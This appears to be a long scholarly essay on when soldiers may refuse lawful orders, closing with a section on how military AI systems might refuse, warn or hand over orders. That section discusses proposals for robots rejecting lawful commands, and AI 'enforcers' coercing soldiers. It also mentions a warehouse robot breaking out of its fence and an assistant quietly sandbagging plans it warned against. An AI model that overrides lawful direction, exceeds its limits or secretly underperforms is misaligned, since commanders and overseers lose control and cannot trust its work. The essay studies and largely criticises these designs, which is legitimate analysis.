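Milburn's own record is more sympathetic. *When Not to Obey Orders* (Milburn 2019) describes how he gave food to hungry people in Mogadishu against orders and, to help Kurdish allies, let American teams fire on Islamic State positions without a general's approval. But he did this because he thought he could get a better result than his superiors' orders would. He adds that he either had no time to explain or did not expect his superiors to understand. A less capable officer could give the same reasons for disobedience that ends in catastrophe.

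Milburn is more persuasive on how to refuse. He rejects slow-rolling (quietly delaying an order), and gives the example of an order to let gay people serve openly, which the services did receive soon after he wrote. A commander who sincerely opposed the change could delay it for years, and nobody could hold him to account. The example also shows why any right to refuse has to be narrow, because officers who believe that equal treatment is immoral may feel just as certain in their consciences as the lieutenant does.

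Some writers try to limit refusal by basing it on the standards of the military profession. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argues that professional integrity sometimes requires officers to disobey. Don Snider, who taught at the Army War College, compares officers with doctors, who may refuse a treatment that is "not medically indicated" however much the patient wants it. His examples of orders an officer may refuse include one to plan a war of aggression. The comparison is limited because a patient can find another doctor, while an elected government has only one army and cannot carry out its decision if all the generals refuse.

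Graham Parsons, a philosopher who taught at West Point, argues that political neutrality can, in extreme cases, require officers to refuse lawful orders. Officers usually stay neutral by obeying whoever wins the election. But if a president found a lawful pretext to post troops outside the opposition's campaign offices in the week before an election, an army that obeyed would be helping one side, whatever its officers thought of the candidates.

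Outside the Beltway's *Lawful But Unethical Orders*, a response to Parsons, asks whether officers should substitute their judgment for the commander-in-chief's. The question is serious because refusing would also affect the election, and the president's supporters would say the army had taken the other side. But obeying would not be neutral either. Parsons's argument is strongest when the order's partisan purpose is plain, and much weaker when troops are facing a real riot that happens to embarrass the president, because there is then a public reason to send them and either choice will please one party.

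### General Milley and the oath

In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US officer, came close to facing such a case. Protests, some of them violent, had spread through Washington, and President Trump was considering the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. On 1 June, Milley walked with the president through Lafayette Square, which police had just cleared of protesters. He appeared in photographs and later apologised for having been there.

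On 2 June Milley issued a memo to all the services reminding troops of their oath to the Constitution. An essay in Common Dreams (2020) pointed out that the oath might conflict with what the president could order them to do in American cities. The essay held that troops remain morally responsible even for lawful acts, but that a soldier's worry about an order's constitutionality cannot decide the matter, because people higher up usually judge that.

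The president did not invoke the Act, so no one had to choose, which makes the memo hard to judge. Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told the podcast Wisconsin Law in Action that Milley was implying soldiers should disobey. Yet Milley did not call the expected order illegal, and he later told Congress how easily a president can invoke the Act. Braver says that to a lawyer, an order that is lawful but violates the Constitution is "a paradox or maybe just nonsense". Milley may instead have wanted troops to remember the protesters' rights while carrying out whatever orders came. Soldiers reading the memo had to guess which he meant, and that is a serious fault in a message about obedience.

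Reports of Milley's conduct at the end of Trump's term caused a larger dispute. According to *The Good Officer* (Dehn, 2022), Milley took steps to prevent China from miscalculating American intentions and to guard against an unjustified first use of nuclear weapons. Some people accused him of treason before the full account was public, and others worried about the effect on civil-military relations. The president had not ordered a launch, so Milley was guarding against an order he feared. That is harder to defend than refusing an order he had received, because civilians cannot overrule a precaution they don't know about.

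### Braver's rule

Milley's memo led Braver to ask whether other officers understood their oath the same way. He carried out a six-month ethnography at a military college, closely observing the people there. He also interviewed writers of Army doctrine and drew on a first-person account from an officer who had defied an order about transgender service members.

Braver found an influential view that officers swear their oath to the Constitution and its ideals, and that these are the main source of their professional code. On this view, an order can comply with every statute and still violate the oath. He takes the view seriously but thinks it makes refusal too easy.

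His argument depends on separating private morality, which applies to everyone, from professional ethics, which apply to members of a profession because of the job they do. Professional ethics may permit acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as killing enemy soldiers. An officer who objects to an order because of a private belief about war is therefore in a different position from one ordered to campaign for a candidate. Campaigning would damage the public trust the military needs.

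Other professions have settled what their members should do when the law and their ethics conflict. The American Medical Association tells doctors that "ethical responsibilities should supersede legal duties". Lawyers must follow the law, even when doing so hurts a client. Officers have no settled answer, because their ethics require them to obey civilians but also forbid some things civilians might lawfully order. Braver recalls the political scientist Samuel Huntington's account of German generals under Hitler, who resigned, returned, obeyed and disobeyed. One resolved the conflict by joining his regiment at the front and walking into enemy fire.

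Braver argues that officers should disobey an order only if it is illegal or "manifestly unethical". The ethical violation must be flagrant, and the profession as a whole must recognise it as a violation. An officer can look for that agreement in military journals and classrooms, where officers argue about such cases. If officers still disagree about a kind of order, they must obey it.

The officer must also refuse openly, tell the commander why and accept the risk of a court-martial. Braver compares this with Martin Luther King's civil disobedience, in which accepting punishment shows respect for the legal system. He hopes that a panel of fellow officers might acquit someone who broke the law to uphold the professional ethic they share. If they convict, the verdict is somewhat like a lawyer's disbarment, because the officer's own profession has rejected the officer's justification.

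Under this rule the lieutenant should not refuse to clear the flats. Armies have long requisitioned buildings, and good officers would disagree about whether this eviction is justified. The lieutenant can still object and ask to be excused.

### Whether professional consensus is enough

Consensus is a useful check on one officer's certainty, because an officer who believes an order is monstrous but cannot find other experienced officers who agree has good reason to reconsider. Braver's rule would stop most of the refusals Kohn fears, including those by officers who mistake a policy disagreement for a moral emergency.

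But an officer may not recognise a consensus in time. Braver cites Milley's walk through Lafayette Square as a patent violation of the military's ethic, and says everyone in the military establishment saw it as a huge mistake. That agreement formed after the photographs appeared. If Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs with about forty years' service, could miss a patent violation while taking part in it, a captain with ten minutes to decide may miss one too.

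The easiest cases may also not need the rule. Braver's other example is attending a political rally in uniform. Defense Department regulations already restrict this, so an order to do it would probably be unlawful unless someone with the authority to change the regulation had already done so. The rule is mainly useful when people broadly agree that an act is wrong but no law forbids it, and there may not be many such cases.

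Officers can share the same values and still disagree about what to do. The U.S. Army's list of values includes duty, which is a reason to carry out the eviction, and respect, meaning to "treat people as they should be treated", which is a reason not to. The war college survey suggests that officers disagree about how to respond even in extreme cases, since barely half expected to resign if civilians used the military for one political faction. Many of the others may have thought the order just as unethical but preferred to stay and resist it in another way.

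A consensus can also be wrong. When President Truman ordered the armed forces to integrate in 1948, many senior officers believed that mixed units would fight badly. Braver could answer that this belief was about effectiveness, not ethics. But officers have a professional duty to protect their soldiers' lives, and a general who thought integration would get soldiers killed could have described it as a breach of that duty. Refusing Truman's order would still have been wrong even if nearly every general had agreed that it breached their duty. Agreement among officers shows that an objection is not one person's eccentricity, but it does not show that the officers are right and the elected president is mistaken.

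The court-martial is a weaker safeguard than Braver hopes. Levy also acted on a professional ethic, but it was a doctor's, and a military court judged him. A panel may acquit someone who plainly broke the law, but no defendant can count on it. And if Maurer is right about Articles 90 and 92, a general who refuses the president directly may never face a court-martial for disobedience. The president would dismiss the general instead, so no panel of officers would decide whether the refusal was justified. Officers would then be least able to get Braver's test by their peers when they refuse presidential orders, the ones that first interested him.

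Braver says, fairly, that he has made the conflict less frequent and less severe without resolving it. His rule is a good way to exclude refusals, but an officer who passes its test needs a further reason to think that defying an elected government is right.

### A safe harbour in law

In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), Maurer considers orders to use force inside the United States that appear lawful but threaten the public's constitutional liberties. A general who obeys may help the president violate those liberties, but refusing undermines civilian control, which the Constitution also protects. Maurer argues that existing military law and theories of civil-military relations do not settle what the general should do. He proposes that Congress deal with part of the problem in advance.

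He proposes a limited safe harbour, a statute that would protect an officer who defies such an order under specified conditions. He wants it to restrain the president and to give officers a procedure, so that the general does not have to invent one during a crisis. It would have to fit with military criminal law, professional norms, civilian control and the Bill of Rights.

The proposal partly answers Kohn's objection. If Congress has authorised the refusal, the general's autonomy comes from a civilian political institution. Voters could also see the rule beforehand and elect people to change it, which they cannot do with a consensus among officers.

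The statute's conditions would be hard to write. Generals could use loose conditions to resist policies they dislike, while strict ones might cover only orders that are already unlawful. A president could also argue that Congress has no power to license disobedience to the commander-in-chief. Even if the statute survived that challenge, the president could still replace a general with one willing to give the order.

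Maurer's proposed statute would not help the lieutenant at the flats, because it covers only the most senior officers and force used at home. A broader right to refuse immoral orders would be far harder to limit. The statute would also change the kind of order the general is facing. Once Congress has defined the orders that officers may defy, a general who refuses one is relying on the law and no longer has to claim that conscience or the professional ethic outranks it.

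## Whether the three categories hold steady

Maurer's safe harbour would let officers lawfully disobey some orders that they can now only call immoral. If a statute can move an order from one category to another, the three categories may be less stable than the graded scheme requires. The scheme assigns a different response to each category, so a soldier who misclassifies an order is likely to respond wrongly.

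A classification that people can act on should pass five tests:

1. Each order falls into one class only.
2. Every questionable order falls into some class.
3. Competent judges who know the same facts choose the same class.
4. The class does not shift with the recipient's rank or country, or with what people learn later.
5. Knowing the class settles what to do.

### One row of houses

Suppose a battalion holds the edge of a captured town. Twelve empty houses stand in front of its machine guns, and the colonel orders an engineer lieutenant to blow them up to give the gunners a clear field of fire. The versions below change the facts but not the wording of the order.

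The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the destruction is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". The Fourth Geneva Convention sets a similar test for an occupying army. If the front has moved forty kilometres away and nobody expects an attack, an order to demolish enemy property there serves no military need and is unlawful.

Now suppose there is a slight need, because the houses hide the corner of a field that an enemy patrol might cross. The order is probably still unlawful, because a slight advantage does not make destruction imperative. A lieutenant who treated the order as merely unwise, because the view isn't worth the explosives, would advise against it but then obey and destroy twelve homes.

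The order is lawful but unwise only if the need is serious and the method is poor. Suppose the enemy will probably attack through the houses within two days. The colonel reasonably believes that demolishing them will deny the attackers cover. The lieutenant has fought in other towns and expects the rubble to hide the attackers better than the walls do. Even if the lieutenant is right, the order is lawful, because the law judges commanders on the information they had.

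An American tribunal at Nuremberg took this approach when it judged General Lothar Rendulic in 1948. His army had burned houses across Finnmark, in northern Norway, in late 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit, which turned out to be weaker than he feared. The tribunal accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might have been unnecessary, but it cleared him of that charge because he had honestly judged it necessary at the time. It did not clear him of other charges.

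The people of Finnmark lost their homes as the Arctic winter began. Suppose the colonel's need is real and the method sound, but the families who fled the town will return in November. The lieutenant thinks it wrong to leave them without roofs for the sake of a position the battalion will abandon in a week. The necessity rule does not expressly require the colonel to weigh the families' hardship in winter against the field of fire. The treaty rule protecting what civilians need to survive mainly restrains armies that destroy such things to deny them to people, which is not the colonel's purpose. The order is therefore arguably lawful but immoral. Its lawfulness is only arguable because the destruction is not imperative if moving two machine guns would work as well.

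Finally, suppose the engineers find three old people in a cellar. The lieutenant can get them out and must, because setting off the charges with them inside would be killing civilians. If the battalion were instead shelling the houses from a distance because enemy troops had moved in, the law of attack would require it to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The law would also forbid the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

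| Facts | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects an attack | Unlawful | No military need |
| The gunners would see slightly better | Probably unlawful, though it looks unwise | A slight advantage is not an imperative need |
| An attack is likely, but rubble would help the enemy | Lawful but unwise | The colonel reasonably believes the demolition is necessary |
| An attack is likely, and families return in November | Arguably lawful but immoral | The need is real, unless a milder method would do |
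| Civilians are in the cellar and the engineers can reach them | Manifestly unlawful until they are out | It would knowingly kill civilians |
| Enemy troops hold the houses and civilians shelter there | Depends on the expected harm | The law of attack applies |

Few orders in this example could be unwise but still lawful, because the law requires a strong military reason for destroying someone's home. A colonel needs a much weaker reason to send a company up a ridge at noon. The line between unwise and unlawful therefore depends partly on who will suffer from a bad order. An order with too little military purpose is unlawful if civilians will suffer, but usually only unwise if the army's own soldiers will.

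### Legal rules that contain moral or practical judgement

The necessity rule makes military judgement part of a legal test, and so does American law on obedience. Maurer quotes the Military Judge's Benchbook, a collection of standard trial instructions, under which a command is illegal if it is "arbitrary and unreasonable". A judge can hardly decide whether an order is unreasonable without asking whether it makes military sense.

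If that phrase were read broadly, soldiers would have no duty to obey unwise orders, because a captain who thought the noon attack unreasonable could refuse it as illegal. It has to mean something narrower, such as an order with no sensible connection to any military purpose. Under that reading, the order to attack the ridge at noon is still lawful, because it serves a real aim, though poorly. An order to attack a ridge that the army will hand back half an hour later may be unlawful if the colonel can give no reason for it.

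Applying the law's proportionality rule requires moral judgement. Suppose that shelling a house would destroy a machine gun that is holding up a company, but would probably kill four civilians. No formula can weigh those deaths against the delay, so the commander has to judge how much each matters, and two honest commanders may disagree. If an officer concludes that the deaths would be excessive, and is right, the order is unlawful rather than lawful but immoral, and the proper response is to refuse it rather than only object. The Rome Statute leaves some room for close calls by making such an attack a crime only when the harm is "clearly" excessive.

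Germany's Soldiers Act explicitly includes a moral concept. Under the Act, a soldier who does not follow an order that violates human dignity has not committed disobedience. If a sergeant orders a recruit to crawl through the barracks barking like a dog, a German recruit can simply argue that the order is degrading, while an American recruit would have to show that it had no military purpose or infringed a legal right.

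These rules help soldiers with strong moral or practical objections, since a court may recognise those objections. They also make orders harder to sort. The lieutenant cannot tell whether an order is unlawful or merely immoral by asking whether the objection to it is legal or moral, because "this would kill too many people for too little" may be both.

### How officers sort orders

The definitions separate unlawful orders from the other two kinds, which are lawful. In ordinary speech, the labels overlap. Maurer wrote in 2024 that an order can be "unlawful, unethical, and immoral all in one". A soldier can resolve that overlap by checking the law first. But an order can also be both unwise and immoral, in which case, under the scheme, the soldier should obey but may also leave. Surveys of officers suggest that this overlap is common.

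In Just Security's survey of 221 war-college students, about 87 per cent accepted disobeying some lawful orders that the article calls "immoral or unwise". But the question that apparently produced this figure mentions only "perceived immoral (but lawful)" orders, so the figure is not good evidence about unwise orders.

The question was also leading. It began by quoting General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on the freedom to disobey an order "to accomplish a higher purpose", and went on to ask whether a similar argument could apply to the most senior officers. Agreeing that someone can disobey and stay loyal is a much weaker claim than saying that one would disobey. Most respondents were Army officers, but the survey found no appreciable difference between the services.

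The survey's scenarios mix moral and practical objections. In them, interrogation methods that resemble torture yield "minimal information of value", interning citizens from high-threat countries does not reduce the threat, and the unnecessary war has aims the country cannot achieve. An officer who would resign over any of these might object because the policy is immoral, because it would not work, or both. A researcher could separate these reasons by telling half the officers that the interrogations work and the other half that they do not, then comparing their answers.

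The officers also had to assume that every scenario was lawful. In one, civilian leaders ordered attacks on the families of suspected terrorists, and in another they used "disproportionate military means" that would kill hundreds of thousands more civilians. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and a disproportionate attack is unlawful if "disproportionate" has its legal meaning. Some officers who said they would resign may not have believed that the scenarios were lawful.

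In a 2010 survey, Milburn asked 20 officers from every service and two foreign countries "under what circumstances (short of an illegal order)" a professional is justified in dissenting or disobeying. All 20 said they would sometimes disobey a lawful order, but the question presupposed that such circumstances exist, so their unanimity shows little.

Besides the officer who named mission failure as a reason to disobey, one would disobey an order he deemed immoral, and another would disobey an order that would get someone hurt or killed "needlessly". Needless death is both a practical failure and a moral wrong. These officers seem to have sorted orders by how bad the result would be, which is roughly how Milburn defines an immoral order.

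An older survey, of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s, found that soldiers distinguished more sharply between illegal and immoral orders. Maurer quotes its main finding. The soldiers most committed to the military, who tended to be senior and satisfied with it, were the most likely both to accept obeying legal orders "even if immoral" and to reject obeying "definite illegal orders, such as participation in war crimes". This is close to the line the graded scheme draws between law and conscience. However, the passage Maurer quotes gives no percentages and includes nothing on unwise orders, and the survey covered one kind of unit nearly fifty years ago.

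All three surveys either told respondents whether an order was legal or asked only about legal orders. They therefore measured what soldiers think they should do once they know an order's category, but didn't test whether soldiers would choose the same category themselves. This is a more important limitation than their samples. Maurer says nobody has studied what leads a service member without legal training to believe that an order is lawful. He suspects it depends mainly on the superior's rank, how routine the task is, and how much the subordinate trusts the superior. Of these, only the routineness of the task concerns what the order requires, and a routine task can still be illegal.

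Legal experts also disagree. Government lawyers approved the boat strikes, but according to Maurer, most outside experts, including all but one or two of the former judge advocates among them, concluded that the strikes were illegal. In *Renewed Moral Ownership*, a paper from a 2026 Army ethics symposium, Garlock observes that soldiers hear the same strikes and domestic deployments described as both plainly just and plainly unjust. He advises soldiers to trust the authorities who decide to use force and to take full responsibility for how they themselves fight. This advice would leave soldiers far fewer orders to sort, but it helps less when whether a particular killing is lawful depends on the decision to use force, as it does if the government is wrong to say it is at war with the cartels.

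When an order seems both unwise and immoral, an officer can ask whether they would still object if the plan were certain to work. The captain at the ridge would stop objecting if the plan were certain to succeed at noon with few losses, so the captain's objection is practical. The lieutenant's objection is moral, because leaving families without roofs would still seem wrong even if the plan worked. The question is less useful for an order that wastes lives, because the waste makes the order both unwise and immoral.

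### Rank, country and hindsight

Rank changes the response to an order more than it changes the order's category. If a general and a lieutenant each think a lawful order is immoral, the general may be able to retire when the lieutenant cannot. Milburn argues that officers' obligation to exercise moral judgement grows as they rise closer to policymaking. In his 2010 article, he left judgements about whether to go to war to the highest-ranking officers.

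The category an order falls into can depend on which country's law applies. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq, ruling that freedom of conscience protected him. An American court-martial had sent Captain Levy to prison for a refusal based on medical ethics. If a German and an American officer in the same allied headquarters had the same moral objection to the same order, the German might be legally free to refuse it while the American was not.

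Later facts about the battlefield should not change an order's category, as the Rendulic case shows, but later court rulings can. The Supreme Court's 2006 ruling on the Guantanamo detainees meant, by Milburn's count, that the government had been violating the Geneva Conventions for more than four years. An officer who in 2003 thought the detainees' treatment lawful but immoral had put it in the wrong category, as had many of the government's lawyers. Milburn does not claim that the officers involved should have seen this. A soldier can use only the classification available at the time, which may be wrong for years when the law is disputed.

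### Lawful orders that do harm only together

Some harm comes only from several orders combined. Suppose that four officers each receive an order in the month before an election. One is told to move trucks to an armoury in the capital, another to cancel leave for a company of military police, a third to take over the security of a public building from civilian guards, and a fourth to transfer a colonel who has been asking questions. Each order is lawful and has a plausible reason, and none looks especially unwise or immoral. All four officers therefore obey, and together their actions put troops around the building where officials will count the votes.

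Shulkitas wrote about this kind of case in September 2026, borrowing the scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's term "autocratic legalism" for a series of legally authorised acts that together hollow out a constitution. He compares them to the seams a welder lays in a warship's hull, which each look small, so that the ship's purpose is clear only when it is finished. His examples include loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions and deployments that the letter of a law permits but its drafters never intended.

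Shulkitas calls the result constitutional corrosion, and defines it as using lawful discretion to disable or bypass an institution's independent role, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. Congress losing a dispute with the president is ordinary politics, but a president who used lawful transfers to remove every officer likely to answer Congress's questions would fit the definition. Shulkitas does not argue that such a pattern exists today.

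Shulkitas rejects refusal as the first response because it would place military judgement above the elected government. He also rejects resignation as a first step. Instead, he proposes that officers send a written concern to the commander and a copy to an inspector general, which he calls "deliberative friction". The record lets an institution with a wider view compare one officer's partial information with that of others. He wants a formal process in which commanders must respond, inspectors general keep the records and Congress oversees the system.

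A simple calculation shows why pooling the fragments could help. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is planning to misuse the troops, and that each odd order is twice as likely with such a plan as without one. An officer who sees one odd order should raise the estimate only to about 2 per cent, and has little reason to do more than mention the order. An inspector general who sees ten should double the original odds of 1 to 99 ten times, which gives odds of 1,024 to 99, or a chance of about 91 per cent.

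The result depends on the ten signs being independent. If ten officers write because they all saw the same alarming news report, their letters together are little more evidence than one letter. The inspector general also has to allow for the hundreds of officers who received ordinary orders and wrote nothing, or a large army will seem to contain many plots. The threshold for writing therefore matters, because a duty to report every slight unease would make the serious reports hard to find.

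The remedy is also slow. Dehn points out that whistleblower laws start investigations but do not immediately stop the abuse, and argues that sometimes only resistance or outright disobedience inside the executive branch can prevent grave constitutional harm. In the election example, the inspector general might not report until after the count. A president can also replace the inspector general, as President Trump did at the Defense Department in January 2025. Records that also reach Congress would be harder to suppress.

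*The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* (Lee, 2025) considers what senior officers should do about apparently lawful orders that undermine democracy. Lee would reserve outright disobedience for orders that are in fact unlawful, but thinks public resignation may now be justified as a form of whistleblowing, because the Pentagon discloses so little. A general's resignation draws attention faster than a file does, but the general has to know that there is a pattern, and the officers who moved the trucks and cancelled the leave don't know that there is one.

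A fourth class of "corrosive" orders would not solve the problem, because nothing in the order to move the trucks would mark it as corrosive. The graded scheme is applied to one order at a time, and this harm becomes visible only when somebody examines several. Shulkitas's written concern, which the officer puts on record while still obeying, is therefore better understood as an addition to the scheme than as a response to another kind of order.

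### Whether clear cases are enough

A defender of the scheme can accept all this and reply that a practical rule only needs clear central cases. An order to shoot a prisoner is clearly unlawful, and an order to attack at noon when dusk would be better is clearly unwise. A soldier who learns such cases well will respond correctly to many orders without a theory of where the boundaries lie.

Uncertainty about the category also matters less because the responses often begin the same way. Whether the engineer lieutenant thinks the demolition is unwise, immoral or possibly unlawful, the first step is to tell the colonel why before anyone lays the charges. The colonel may then move the machine guns, and nobody needs to decide which category applies. The differences matter if the colonel hears the objection and still insists on the demolition.

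The category then determines the response to manifestly unlawful orders, which soldiers must refuse, and to most unwise ones, which they must obey. But it doesn't determine whether the lieutenant should object, ask to be excused or leave when a lawful order seems immoral, and these choices lead to different results. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* describes such an officer as bound by a professional code that demands both obedience and defiance. Braver would allow an officer to disobey a lawful order only if it is "manifestly unethical", a limit that also tries to rely on clear cases.

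The defence is weakest where clear cases are rare. Maurer believes that most problematic orders fall "in shades of gray", and if he is right, most of the difficult orders soldiers face will not closely match the examples they learned. A rule built on clear cases therefore needs a default for the rest. American law lets soldiers assume that an order is lawful, which protects the chain of command better than it protects the people an unlawful order would harm. Soldiers can reduce the risk to those people by asking about the facts before obeying, when there is time.

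Lee recommends that officers decide in advance where their legal and moral red lines are, discuss them with people who will hold them to account, and picture how they would act. This would help an officer recognise a clear case under pressure. For example, an engineer who has already thought about people hiding in cellars is more likely to search the cellars before laying the charges. Hard orders would still be difficult to classify.

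## What refusing, advising and objecting would mean for a military AI

The graded scheme tells people how to respond to an order once they have categorised it correctly. To build the scheme into a machine, engineers would have to turn each response into a response type, meaning one of a fixed set of ways a system can behave when given an instruction.

How a military AI should respond to an order depends on what kind of system it is. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should stop debating military "AI" in general, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, software that helps officers decide raises different problems from a weapon that attacks without an operator. Three kinds of system are likely to receive something like an order: a weapon given a target, a planning assistant that works for a staff officer,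 and an agent that pursues a goal by passing tasks to other systems.

### One order, three systems

Suppose a brigade commander orders a strike on a fuel depot. Enemy tanks refuel there, so it is normally a lawful target. The order is unlawful if displaced families are camped beside the depot and the strike would kill far more of them than destroying the fuel could justify. It is unwise if the brigade expects to capture the depot within a week and will need the fuel. It is arguably lawful but immoral if nobody is nearby but it is January and the town depends on the depot's fuel for heating.

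| Kind of order | Response type | Armed drone | Planning assistant | Agent that passes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Decline and report | Holds fire, turns back and sends its images to headquarters | Will not plan the strike, gives the reason and suggests lawful alternatives | Sends no tasks that serve the strike, recalls any already sent and reports why |
| Possibly unlawful | Ask before acting | Circles while an operator checks the fence | Lists the facts it lacks | Holds back any task that nobody could undo |
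| Unwise | Warn, then comply | Warns before launch, then strikes if the commander confirms | Points out that the brigade will need the fuel, then writes the best plan it can | Warns the commander, then carries out the order in full |
| Lawful but immoral | Record an objection, then comply | Logs an objection that its designers wrote in advance | Describes the effect on the town in a note that stays with the plan | Attaches the objection to every task, so that people further down can read it |
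| Lawful but immoral, after the commander rejects the objection | Hand the task to a human | Gives control to a pilot, or flies home | Leaves the plan for a staff officer to write | Passes the strike to a named officer and continues its other work |

Refusing an order is harder for an armed drone than it was for the private at My Lai who would not shoot. He could keep his rifle down, but a drone that refuses in mid-air is still flying and carrying explosives. Its designers must decide in advance whether it then circles, returns or crashes in an empty field, and each of these can hurt somebody.

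Warnings work best when they come from the planning assistant, for the same reason that an officer should object before the colonel decides. The drone gets its order last, when other units may already be relying on the strike and the enemy may be jamming the radio. "Warn, then comply" must also mean complying fully. An assistant that warned against the strike and then wrote a poor plan would be slow-rolling, and the staff might never notice. Testers could check for this by comparing its plans for orders it warned against with its plans for similar orders it accepted without warning.

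The agent could carry out an unlawful order without any other system having enough information to object. It might tell one system to jam the phones around the depot, another to fuel a drone and a third to bomb a set of coordinates. None of them would have information about the families, much as none of the four officers in the election example could see the plan they were part of. The agent therefore has to check the whole order before dividing it, and give the other systems the relevant facts.

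A military AI also has to know who has the authority to give it orders. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) ask what the chain of command among AI agents is, and what the legal position is when an agent exceeds its authority. They point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act on a network, but not whether anyone had validly granted it the legal authority to do so. A system that checks only passwords and credentials would therefore fail to detect orders that exceed the sender's authority.

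### The guide-dog model

For some years, roboticists have studied machines that decline instructions, mostly outside the military. Mirsky (2025) uses guide dogs as a model in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Trainers teach a guide dog to obey its handler, but to stay put if the handler says "forward" when a car is coming.

The model, which Mirsky developed with a colleague, has five steps. The system keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants now, then how the handler means to achieve it. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it mediates, which can mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

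In earlier work, Briggs and Scheutz gave a robot a procedure for evaluating a single command and explaining any refusal. Mirsky wants the system to consider the whole plan. For example, a guide robot might see that the next left turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. It would then suggest another route before they turn. A planning assistant built this way could mention the brigade's need for fuel when the staff first discuss the depot, while the plan is still easy to change.

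But the comparison with guide dogs supports overriding a human in the wrong cases. A dog that refuses to step in front of a car serves its handler's own aim of staying alive. The closest military equivalent is refusing an unwise order, which would defeat what the commander wants. Under the graded scheme, a subordinate should obey such an order, partly because a colonel often knows things the captain does not, whereas a guide dog's handler cannot see the car. With an unlawful order, the commander may know that families are at the fence. Refusing then protects strangers from the person giving the order, which guide dogs are not trained to do.

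Mirsky also describes much bolder disobedience by more autonomous machines. A warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a fully autonomous agent might reject its mission. Neither behavior should be built into a weapon. Captain Rockwood's case showed that even a soldier with a serious complaint may not take over the mission. A military system that refuses an order should likewise do no more than decline the unlawful act, make itself safe and report.

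### What has no machine counterpart

People take a general's resignation seriously partly because the general gives up a career. A machine has no career, pension or liberty to lose, so a commander can judge a planning assistant's recorded objection only by the reasons given and by how often the assistant's earlier objections turned out to be sound. A machine also cannot accept punishment, which Braver requires of an officer who openly refuses a lawful order.

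Soldiers also differ from one another. At My Lai, Dursi refused to fire into the ditch, although Meadlo did. Copies of one model that receive the same order and the same information will usually respond alike. This could make refusal far more effective, because a commander whose first drone refuses to kill prisoners could not simply send another. But if the copies wrongly refuse a lawful order, the army may lose the use of all its drones when it needs them, and an enemy who learns what triggers a refusal could stage those conditions. If the copies wrongly obey an unlawful order, there will probably be no exception like Dursi.

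Losing those differences matters for politics as well as for battle. Civilian control depends on soldiers being willing to obey, so they can obstruct proper orders but also block improper ones. A leader with enough machines that always comply would need very few people willing to obey. If the machines can refuse, whoever decides which orders they refuse gains much of the power that thousands of soldiers used to hold.

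Handing a task to a human is the closest equivalent to exit in the table, but it has only some of exit's effects. When a lieutenant leaves the army over an eviction, the lieutenant avoids acting against conscience and the army loses an officer. A handover has neither effect, but it can put the order before a person who is able to refuse it and whom a court can try.

The value of handing a decision to a person depends on that person's situation. Suppose the agent passes the depot strike to a duty officer at two in the morning, with a note about the town's heating. If she has twenty minutes and can telephone the commander, she will think about a question that everyone else may have missed. If it is her fortieth handover since midnight and the screen shows a large "approve" button, she will probably press it. Even at its best, a handover is more like a lieutenant asking to be excused than a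 general resigning, because somebody else will probably carry out the order. Handover is also impossible for a missile three seconds from its target, because nobody has time to take over the decision.

### Whether machines should be able to refuse

In a 2021 law review article, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that robots should refuse unlawful orders and some lawful ones. They start from commanders' duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a robot can catch a commander's mistakes, they reason, future commanders will have to use it and respect its decision not to follow an order.

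Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement", under which several subsystems each make one determination. The robot would keep verifying the target, weighing the expected harm to civilians, and looking for signs that revenge or self-preservation had motivated the order. If it found human error, it should reject the order even if the order complied with the law of war. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot who has raised the nose too far.

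The argument from precautions is strong for unlawful attacks but much weaker for orders that are lawful but mistaken, because it would take away the commander's right to be wrong. A robot that judged the noon attack on the ridge to be an error would refuse to take part, whatever the colonel's reasons. The article acknowledges in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019, which complicates its comparison with aircraft. The comparison is also limited because instruments can measure a stall, whereas recognising a bad order usually requires judgement.

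In the 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel argues that even refusing unlawful orders has a drawback, because preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. If the commander orders the strike on the depot and the drone turns back because of the families, the commander has neither complied with the law nor quite broken it. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing" and thinks we should at least name it before taking it to war. Many people assume instead that a weapon able to refuse would help its users obey the law. Amnesty International, for instance, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

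The families at the fence would have good reason not to care about this distinction, so it is a poor argument for removing the drone's ability to turn back. It is a better argument against relying on that ability, because a commander who stops checking for civilians and leaves it to the drone also leaves them unprotected if smoke blinds its camera. An army could reduce this danger by requiring the commander to check anyway and by investigating each refusal as a near miss.

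A machine could also do more than refuse. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to help villagers and confronted Calley. When he went to get people out of a bunker, he told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a "Thompson drone" circling above a similar massacre. They call an AI system a tool if it has little discretion over goals, a coach if it has more but the soldiers can ignore it, and an enforcer if they can't.

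Many possible designs fall between a coach and an enforcer. A drone that shows the lieutenant pictures of unarmed villagers leaves him free to carry on. He is less free if it also reports to higher headquarters that he ignored the pictures, and not free at all if it threatens to shoot. Probasco and Jang do not recommend any of these designs, and they point out that a commander might fire on the drone to get rid of it.

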